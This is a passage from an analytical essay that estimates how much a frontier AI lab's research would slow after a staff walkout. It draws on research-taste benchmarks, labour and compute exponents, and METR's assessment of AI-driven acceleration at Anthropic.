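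This is partly an artefact of averaging. The model works as if every researcher chose an equal share of the lab's experiments, so when the weaker researchers are removed, better researchers choose the experiments in their place. Some of that gain could be real, since a bad experiment uses compute that a good one could have used. But a lab can get the same gain without losing anybody by having its best researchers choose the experiments and everyone else run them. Labs presumably do this already to some extent, in which case their taste starts well above 1.09 and has less room to rise. The best tenth would also have less time for each experiment, which the model doesn't include.

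Averaging, by contrast, gives too little weight to the very best researchers. In a lab of a thousand, the top three would account for only about 1% of the lab's taste. Kwa thinks they contribute more than that, because they set directions for everyone else. The modellers agreed that the average wasn't ideal and had meant to replace it, but didn't get to it in time. They thought a faithful version would be complicated, since it would probably have to track how much compute each person and each AI can use.

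As a rough example, suppose a lab's taste is halfway between its average researcher's and its best researcher's. In a lab of a thousand, that gives (1.09 + 3.7) / 2 ≈ 2.4. If the best tenth leave, the best person remaining has a taste of about 1.72, and the lab's taste falls to about 1.35, a loss of 44%, compared with 11% under simple averaging. If only the best tenth stay, the lab's taste rises by 22%, compared with 95% under simple averaging. If a random tenth stay, the best of them will typically have a taste of about 2.7, and the lab loses about 21%. The halfway point is arbitrary, but the more a lab relies on a few people to set its direction, the more it loses when they leave and the less it gains when others leave.

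AI with average research taste would make the best researchers relatively more important. In the model, once AI matches the median researcher and replaces everyone below that level, the weaker half of the staff add nothing to the lab's taste. If that taste is calculated as a simple average, the best tenth of researchers then raise it above the AI's level by about as much as the next four-tenths combined. Losing the best tenth alone would lower the lab's taste by about 9%.

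In a real walkout, the staff who leave are unlikely to be a random sample. The best researchers usually have the most offers from other companies, though a lab would also try hardest to keep them. How much the lab would lose if they left depends on how good AI's own research taste is, and researchers have only recently started to measure that.

### Why early studies overrated AI's ideas

The early evidence came mostly from people judging ideas on paper. In a 2024 study, experts in language processing rated AI's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Chenglei Si and colleagues then tested the ideas in practice for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either an expert or an AI. The researchers carried out the projects, and reviewers scored the results.

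Scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones once the ideas were tried. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that expected effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ones. AI ideas led on this measure by 6.00 to 4.83 beforehand and trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 afterwards, although the final difference wasn't statistically significant. Excitement scores fell by 1.76 points for AI ideas and rose slightly for human ones.

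These results are weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the ideas came from systems that are now two years old. But they are a reason to distrust any test that judges only proposals. Reviewers have to guess whether a proposed idea will work, and in this study they overrated the AI's ideas.

### Designing experiments for a given problem

The best recent test is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which lets an AI run its experiments and scores the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn published the full results in October, but the preliminary results had already influenced Lifland's forecast. The test has eight AI research problems, such as choosing which documents to train a small language model on. The AI being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI writes all the code so that weak coding can't hide good judgement. Each attempt gets 40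 hours on one high-end chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They measured taste by how much compute it saves. By this measure, an AI that needs 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40 has twice the expert's taste.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best AI's score had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, while a human expert cost $9,123.

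AI's lead over people is less dramatic when measured only by the quality of the final result, regardless of compute. By that measure, AI's performance has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. So recent systems have improved mostly at reaching a good result quickly, and less at reaching a better one.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human solutions. People and AI both mostly combined known methods, which may be all that anyone can do in 40 hours of compute. The test doesn't measure whether people would invent more than AI if they had a year.

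People were still better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. One experienced person could correct these habits across many projects at once.

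The problems were unusually well defined, because AI could check its score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5's taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance. The human experts always had a score, so 0.54 isn't a fair comparison with people. Still, a lab's hardest problems often have no clear score, and much of its staff's value may come from deciding what to measure.

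*TasteVal* suggests, but doesn't prove, that *a* is now high for designing small experiments on a given problem, because the experts worked without AI, and a person with Opus 5.5 might do much better than either alone. The test also leaves out choosing the problem, and the best of two or three experts on each problem may not be as good as a frontier lab's best researcher.

### Predicting results before running the experiment

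A researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI systems the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, measured against the usual change from one experiment to the next. Random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best systems had closed about half of the gap between those two figures. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by late 2030, a much slower improvement than in designing experiments.

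Training directly on past results may speed this up. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas and tested whether models could pick the idea in each pair that had done better on a benchmark. GPT-5 was right 61% of the time, while a much smaller model trained on other pairs was right 77%. Published ideas aren't typical, since researchers rarely publish their failures, but a frontier lab has records of its own failed experiments. The lab would still have those records after a walkout and could use them to train a replacement for some of the judgement it had lost.

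AI models don't seem to predict an experiment's result any better when they designed it themselves. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six recent models read a new paper, search the literature, propose experiments and estimate the chance that each would reach a chosen threshold. The estimates were better than guessing from the average success rate, but they weren't measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals.

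### Choosing what to work on

AI looks weaker at choosing between research ideas. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, then kept 92 pairs in which the researchers considered one proposal clearly better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most other models did about as well as chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points.

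The people weren't very consistent either. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. After discussion, it rose to 68% counting only strong preferences, and to 77% counting only large differences in score. If one researcher's first opinion is this unreliable, some of what a lab calls good taste may come from researchers arguing with each other. The test also measures agreement with people rather than success, so an AI that disagreed with them and turned out to be right would lose points.

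Kanke's experiment separates having good ideas from picking the best one. The six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven new papers in language processing, and other AI systems carried out and judged them. The judges considered 194, nearly half, to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of the same argument, whether they worked alone or in teams.

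When the models ranked their own proposals, their first choice matched the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the first experiment the model wrote down did almost as well as using its ranking. The study had no human competitors or judges, so it shows that AI isn't very good at choosing among its own ideas, but not that people are better.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents' research proposals with the research people actually published. They gave the agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The proposals resembled the papers people published in 2026 only 18% as closely as those papers resembled each other.

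The agents often chose the same problems as people, for similar reasons, but they rarely arrived at the same approach or research plan. Most of this gap remained even when the agents produced up to 17 times as many proposals.

Matching other people's work is an odd measure of taste, since a lab may gain most from an idea nobody else has had. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals without knowing who wrote them. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests they were mostly bad ideas rather than overlooked good ones. But the experts were again judging proposals rather than finished research. People writing in 2026 could also read each other's new work, which the agents couldn't. And the models included Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which were far from the best available. The low score is therefore weak evidence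 about the AI that frontier labs use.

AI may also be able to learn this kind of judgement. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong and colleagues trained one model to predict which papers would attract more citations, then used its predictions to train another to propose ideas. The second model's ideas scored higher for likely impact than those of strong general-purpose models. Citations partly reflect fashion, though, and a lab cares more about whether an idea improves its next system.

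Anthropic has tried to measure judgement during real research. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed different versions of Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the AI's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

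The improvement is more informative than the 64% because Anthropic selected moments when the person had made a poor choice. An AI could make better choices in most of those moments and still have worse judgement overall. But if AI can catch many of people's mistakes, people might also catch many of AI's, and a lab would then do best with both.

Anthropic let a group of Claude agents work on an open safety problem, how to use a weak AI to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, but the agents hardly needed them after that. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

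Labs still seem to leave research agendas and budgets to people. Kanke cites an early 2026 METR assessment of four frontier labs, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents for either. However, labs may be doing this by choice rather than because AI agents can't make these decisions.

How many people a lab needs for this work depends largely on how much its experiments cost. In Kanke's study, proposing and running five small experiments cost about $15 for an agent working alone and $24 for a team of agents. At that price, a lab can run all five and keep whichever works, so it barely has to choose between them. It does have to choose between training runs that each take up most of its compute for weeks, but it makes few such choices in a year, so a small group of people could make them all.

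## How far research pace depends on labour rather than computing power

A lab needs compute to test its ideas, so with a fixed supply it can run only so many tests a month, however many people or AI systems are thinking up ideas and writing code. Forecasters disagree about how tightly this limits research. How much losing staff would slow research can depend as much on this limit as on which tasks AI can take over.

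Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be nothing worth running on the chips.

People usually bring up the compute bottleneck to argue that automation won't speed up research very much. But if compute is the main limit, losing staff won't slow research very much either. In the equation *R = L^α × C^β*, such a lab has a small labour exponent α, so its output barely responds to labour in either direction. Here is the effect when compute stays the same and nothing replaces the work of the people who leave:

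| α | Pace with ten times the labour | Pace with a tenth of the labour | Fall from a 90% staff loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 68% |

As in Kwa's model, the staff would be marginal only if α were below about 0.046. At that value, even a thousand times as much labour would speed up research by less than 40%. A lab could therefore meet the threshold even if AI had barely sped up its research, or if it used no AI.

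Labs compete fiercely for researchers and pay them highly, which would be odd if nine in ten of them added as little as an exponent that low implies. The exponent could still be that low, though, because a few per cent of extra speed may be worth a lot to a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals.

### The slow company

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies. Each has the same total compute, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year, however much time it has to use it.

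| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Ability | Everyone is a median frontier researcher | Same mix as a frontier lab | Everyone is world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab. AutomatedCorp represents a lab with 200,000 AI copies that each match the best human researcher but work 50 times as fast. AI 2027 makes similar assumptions about the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

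The argument's first premise is that SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The second premise is that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big an improvement as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Both steps increase working time 50-fold, but the step to AutomatedCorp also increases staff 50-fold, compared with 5-fold for the step to NormalCorp. The third premise is that today's labs don't happen to be at the exact point where extra labour stops helping. Together, these premises imply that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

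Anyone who thinks full automation would barely speed up research should therefore expect SlowCorp to nearly keep up with NormalCorp, or explain why not.

To defend the last premise, Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could run the same thought experiment, with a human lab looking to them much like AutomatedCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that extra labour had stopped helping at their level. People would need specific evidence that they, unlike the aliens, had reached that point.

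Several objections give reasons why the two steps might differ. One is that people in a larger workforce hinder each other more. Greenblatt and Lifland allowed for this by making the two changes in staff very unequal. With an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger, each changes effective labour about threefold. Another objection is that a week is an unnaturally short time for people to get anything done. Greenblatt agrees that this probably makes SlowCorp's position worse, and suggests giving it two weeks. A third is that SlowCorp loses its star researchers, while AutomatedCorp gains more of them than it may need.

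The objection most relevant to a walkout is that labs choose how much to spend on people and on chips, so they should already be near the best mix. A large cut to either would then hurt more than a large increase would help. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. He doubts that the effect is large. Machine-learning research used over ten million times as much compute in 2025 as at the time of AlexNet, yet neither labour nor compute became useless. Labs also can't hire people who think 50 times faster.

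That answer works well for the speed and quality of labour but less well for headcount, which labs adjust all the time. Losing people could therefore hurt a lab more than hiring the same number would help it.

A walkout is a milder shock than becoming SlowCorp, because the people who stay keep their full working year. Greenblatt's numbers still give a rough estimate of its effect. SlowCorp has 50 times less time and about 3.1 times less effective labour from its smaller staff, or about 155 times less altogether. If that makes it ten times slower, the exponent on effective labour is

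log 10 / log 155 ≈ 0.46.

Losing nine in ten people cuts effective labour by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, so research slows by a factor of 5^0.46 ≈ 2.1. This fall of about 52% is almost the same as for an α of 0.3 in the first table. The estimate is at least as uncertain as Greenblatt's guess. It also does not adjust for SlowCorp's weaker researchers, who account for some of the tenfold difference.

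In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of their speed. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who are better placed than most to judge, but the paper doesn't quantify the slowdown or give evidence for it.

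All of this concerns the value of research labour, whether humans or AIs supply it. AutomatedCorp's researchers are AIs, so it could lose all its human staff without slowing down.

### Estimates of the labour exponent

One of AI 2027's estimates for the SAR's progress multiplier came from asking five researchers to imagine 30 fast AI copies of every employee. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) appears to describe the same interviews in more detail. In this hypothetical, the lab has enough extra compute to run the copies, while its other compute grows at the usual rate. The researchers estimated that overall progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times, and stressed how unsure they were.

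Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already backlogged. They disagreed about how much more progress better thinking could get from the same compute. Some expected large gains from catching subtle mistakes, stopping hopeless runs early and choosing experiments better, but one argued that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve.

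Small experiments are one way around the limit on compute, and the researchers said coding time usually delays these more than compute does. But some methods work only at scale. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers helps GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-2.

The interviews took place in March 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code, so losing staff would have hurt small experiments most. AI has since taken over much of that coding, so losing staff now would probably hurt them less. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, found the five interviewees through professional contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

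Estimates of what it would take to double a lab's overall progress also imply how much labour matters. Redwood Research thinks doubling would take a serial uplift of about 5.3, and understands the AI Futures Model to imply about 8. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview put the requirement at roughly ten times the fourfold productivity uplift its staff had reported, or about 40. Redwood thinks 40 is far too high, and doubts that the survey behind it measured serial uplift.

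These claims imply very different values of α. The next table uses Redwood's two-thirds share for software research and converts each exponent to headcount with the square-root rule.

| Estimate | Implied α for headcount | Fall in software research from a 90% staff loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's interviews, 2 times faster | 0.09 | 19% |
| Anthropic, uplift of 40 to double progress | 0.12 | 25% |
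| AI Futures Model, uplift of 8 | 0.22 | 40% |
| Redwood Research, uplift of 5.3 | 0.27 | 47% |
| Forethought's interviews, 20 times faster | 0.33 | 53% |

For all of these values of α, staff become marginal only if AI can take over at least some of their work. If α is 0.09, the lab would stay within 10% of its old pace with about 31% of its labour, so AI would need to supply only about a fifth of what people had been doing. If α is 0.33, AI would need to supply well over half.

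The AI Futures Model's equation for experiments gives similar losses. In a lab with no AI, cutting the number of coders by 90% lowers experiment throughput by about 36%, if unlimited coding could speed up research 20-fold. The model's range for that maximum speedup is 2-fold to 200-fold, which gives losses of 12% to 49%. These figures don't include the effect of losing the departing coders' research taste.

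### Whether compute can stand in for people

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on what AI labs bought to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. This is roughly the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, at various points between 2014 and 2024.

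If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits research. The equation with a constant α assumes that σ is exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on how they measured the compute input to research. They estimated σ at 2.58 using raw compute and at −0.10 using the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be no use without extra experiments.

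The answers differ because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Relative to a researcher's wage, a given amount of compute was far cheaper in 2024 than in 2014, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, so it looks as if they were substituting compute for researchers. But an experiment near the size of a frontier model became more expensive relative to wages, and labs kept paying for such experiments instead of relying on more people, so it looks as if they need both compute and researchers.

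The data are too weak to settle which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how labs split their compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training. They applied that ratio to every lab and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also mix researchers with product and operations staff.

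The first estimate is uncertain too, because it depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered σ to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on how well labs can predict the results of large models from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the size is reliable, a lab can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized test. Chan and colleagues consider it unresolved how well such predictions work. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, but these may become less informative about what works as frontier models grow.

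### Why small changes are a poor guide to a 90% loss

The value of σ hardly matters when a lab loses a few people, but it matters a great deal when a lab loses most of them. Suppose that losing 1% of the staff would slow a lab by about 0.3%. With compute fixed and no AI to step in, Whitfill and Wu's form of the equation becomes

pace = (0.7 + 0.3 × *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *L* is labour relative to its starting level. At σ = 1 this turns into *L*^0.3.

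| σ | Pace with ten times the staff | Pace with a tenth of the staff | Fall from a 90% staff loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.9 | 0.66 | 34% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 89% |

A lab couldn't tell which row of the table it was in by watching what happened when a few people joined or left. History doesn't help much either, because labs have mostly grown. Redwood's thirtyfold limit on the range where it trusts its equation applies to increases in labour, not losses. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how well they describe sudden, extreme changes.

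In past data, gains that came from compute may also be counted as researchers' work. Some algorithms help little in small models and a lot in large ones, so they look better as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this bias is probably small if labs measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, though they haven't published the data that would show it.

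In the bottom row of the table, ten times the staff would speed the lab up by only 4%, yet losing nine in ten would almost stop it. This seems to contradict the idea that a compute bottleneck makes staff less important. But the lab starts with just enough people to keep its chips busy with useful experiments, so extra staff would have no free chips to use, and losing staff would leave chips idle.

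AI changes this balance by adding labour. In the worst case for replacing staff, AI multiplies what each person can do but achieves nothing without them. Even then, with an uplift of 10, losing nine in ten people would slow the lab with σ at 0.5 by 27%, compared with 73% without AI. Once the uplift passes about 34, the loss drops below 10%, although the fully staffed lab is then only 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. Its researchers have become marginal because a tenth of them, with AI's help, can make nearly full use of the chips.

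A strict compute limit could make staff marginal even if AI never replaced any of them, but neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model has a limit that strict. Kwa's model puts no ceiling on what labour can achieve with fixed compute. The AI Futures Model has a ceiling, but its σ is about 0.87, so research pace approaches the ceiling very slowly as labour increases. With that model's middle settings, the same test would require an uplift of more than 20 billion.

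### Better algorithms still need compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

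The two statements are consistent if finding a better algorithm takes a lot of compute even when the final training run doesn't. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that compute presumably serves customers, so the total doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on experiments.

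If Kaplan is right that bigger training runs contribute little to overall progress, a walkout would slow that progress somewhat more, because those runs would offset less of the lost research. Halving the pace of software research would slow overall progress by 33% if software research produces two-thirds of it, as Redwood assumes, and by 45% if it produces nine-tenths.

α may still be low even if most progress comes from algorithms, because finding those algorithms can depend mainly on compute, as Kaplan's remark about the most important resource suggests. Some of the gains may have depended more on people. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same error at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.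 The improvement came from later training. In 2024, one of Forethought's interviewees thought that a shortage of talent limited fine-tuning, one kind of later training, more than a shortage of compute did. That may no longer be true, since labs now use far more compute in the later stages.

A lab's accounts could narrow the range for α considerably. If σ is near 1 and a lab divides its research budget sensibly, labour's share of the budget should be close to its exponent. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring labs to report such figures, including how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research.

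## How much AI already speeds up research inside the labs

Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks in 2026, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is the best public estimate of how much AI speeds up a frontier lab, even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other estimates range from almost no speedup to a twelvefold one. Much of the variation comes from whether people measured a programmer's working speed, a researcher's output or the lab's overall progress.

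### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR conducted about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed company data on benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and training compute. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it neither requested nor received access to unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

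The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR could include unreleased models by dating them from when most Anthropic employees got to use them.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore consistent with progress having barely sped up. METR also drew on interviews and on data it couldn't publish. Most of the team settled on a speedup of about two for well-specified tasks, relative to the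 pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

Including other developers' models in the analysis lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less trustworthy.

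Anthropic may instead have made one big jump and then carried on at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as a single step at Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Those models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. This matters because a steeper slope keeps adding to progress, while a jump may not happen again.

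The little evidence since then fits a lasting change. In December, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) noted that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. That 6.9-point gap is about three months of progress at the current trend, which dprkay puts at 29 points a year. A reader calculated that the new score was roughly what one would expect if progress had continued at the pace between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

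Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottleneck details would be especially useful for judging the effect of a walkout, since they might show which parts of the research are held up by the need for human work. But publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

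Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But it depends on labs for access, and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

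### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it was by itself speeding up progress by a factor of

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7,

which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the assessment. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. In its view, much of the initial speedup in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, and AI's share grew afterwards.

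Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If so, the pace of Anthropic's research still depends heavily on how many people it has, and a walkout would presumably slow it a good deal.

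The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that the speedup in Anthropic's models in late 2025 could have come from the same change in training that sped up OpenAI's a year earlier, rather than from coding agents. The pace of frontier progress had already roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which labs train by large-scale trial and error to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024, and their later one was about the same size.

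Nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of the industry's earlier acceleration in three of four measures, and also attributes it to reasoning models. Nostalgebraist's explanation fits less well with METR's judgement that AI was causing most of the acceleration by October 2026. But Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement, as Cotra points out, so outsiders can't weigh them against the explanation. If that explanation is right, AI's help with research accounts for much less than 80% of the speedup.

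Anthropic had privately reached a similar figure. Its public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI of less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

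METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether a lab reports being above or below a threshold depends on how it words the uncertainty.

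### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra estimates in three steps how large a labour uplift it takes to double a lab's overall progress.

First, because training compute didn't start growing faster, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If they used to supply a share *s* of progress, doubling the total requires them to improve

(1 + *s*) / *s*

times as fast. That is 2.5 times if *s* is two-thirds and 3 times if it is a half. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to 2–3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

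She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding better algorithms, so output grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, labs kept progress steady by hiring and adding compute. A lab that moves faster uses up the easy ideas faster, so it needs a growing uplift to hold its new pace. Cotra concludes that after several months of acceleration the required uplift may be about 10, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

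A rough calculation with figures from other models gives a similar answer. Suppose software efficiency used to grow fivefold a year, as Kwa assumed for early 2026, and now improves 2.5 times as fast. After four months, software is about 2.2 times as efficient as it would have been. With the AI Futures Model's median value for how quickly ideas get harder to find, the required uplift rises from 2.5², or 6.25, to

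6.25 × 2.2^(2 × 0.315) ≈ 10.

After a full year at the faster pace, it would be about 29. The answer therefore depends heavily on when AI's contribution began, which METR's published evidence doesn't establish.

Cotra means serial uplift, as if every researcher got ten days for each calendar day. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped Anthropic up this much.

The size of the acceleration matters just as much. The next table repeats her first two steps for several of METR's estimates, and assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress:

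| Measured acceleration | Acceleration due to AI | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Serial labour uplift, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 3.3 | 10.8 |

The required uplift also depends on the labour exponent. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, the uplift would have to be about 3.7 if the exponent is 0.7 and 21 if it is 0.3. An uplift of 10 is a reasonable reading of METR's headline figure, but the public data are also consistent with an uplift of 2.

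### What staff report and what experiments find

Cotra notes that her estimate matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimated in October that the company's strongest internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the reports came from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Staff may also have considered only the tasks they now give to AI, leaving out time spent in meetings or waiting for results.

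An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in spring 2026 put the uplift at about 4. Redwood Research considered a serial uplift that large very unlikely at the time.

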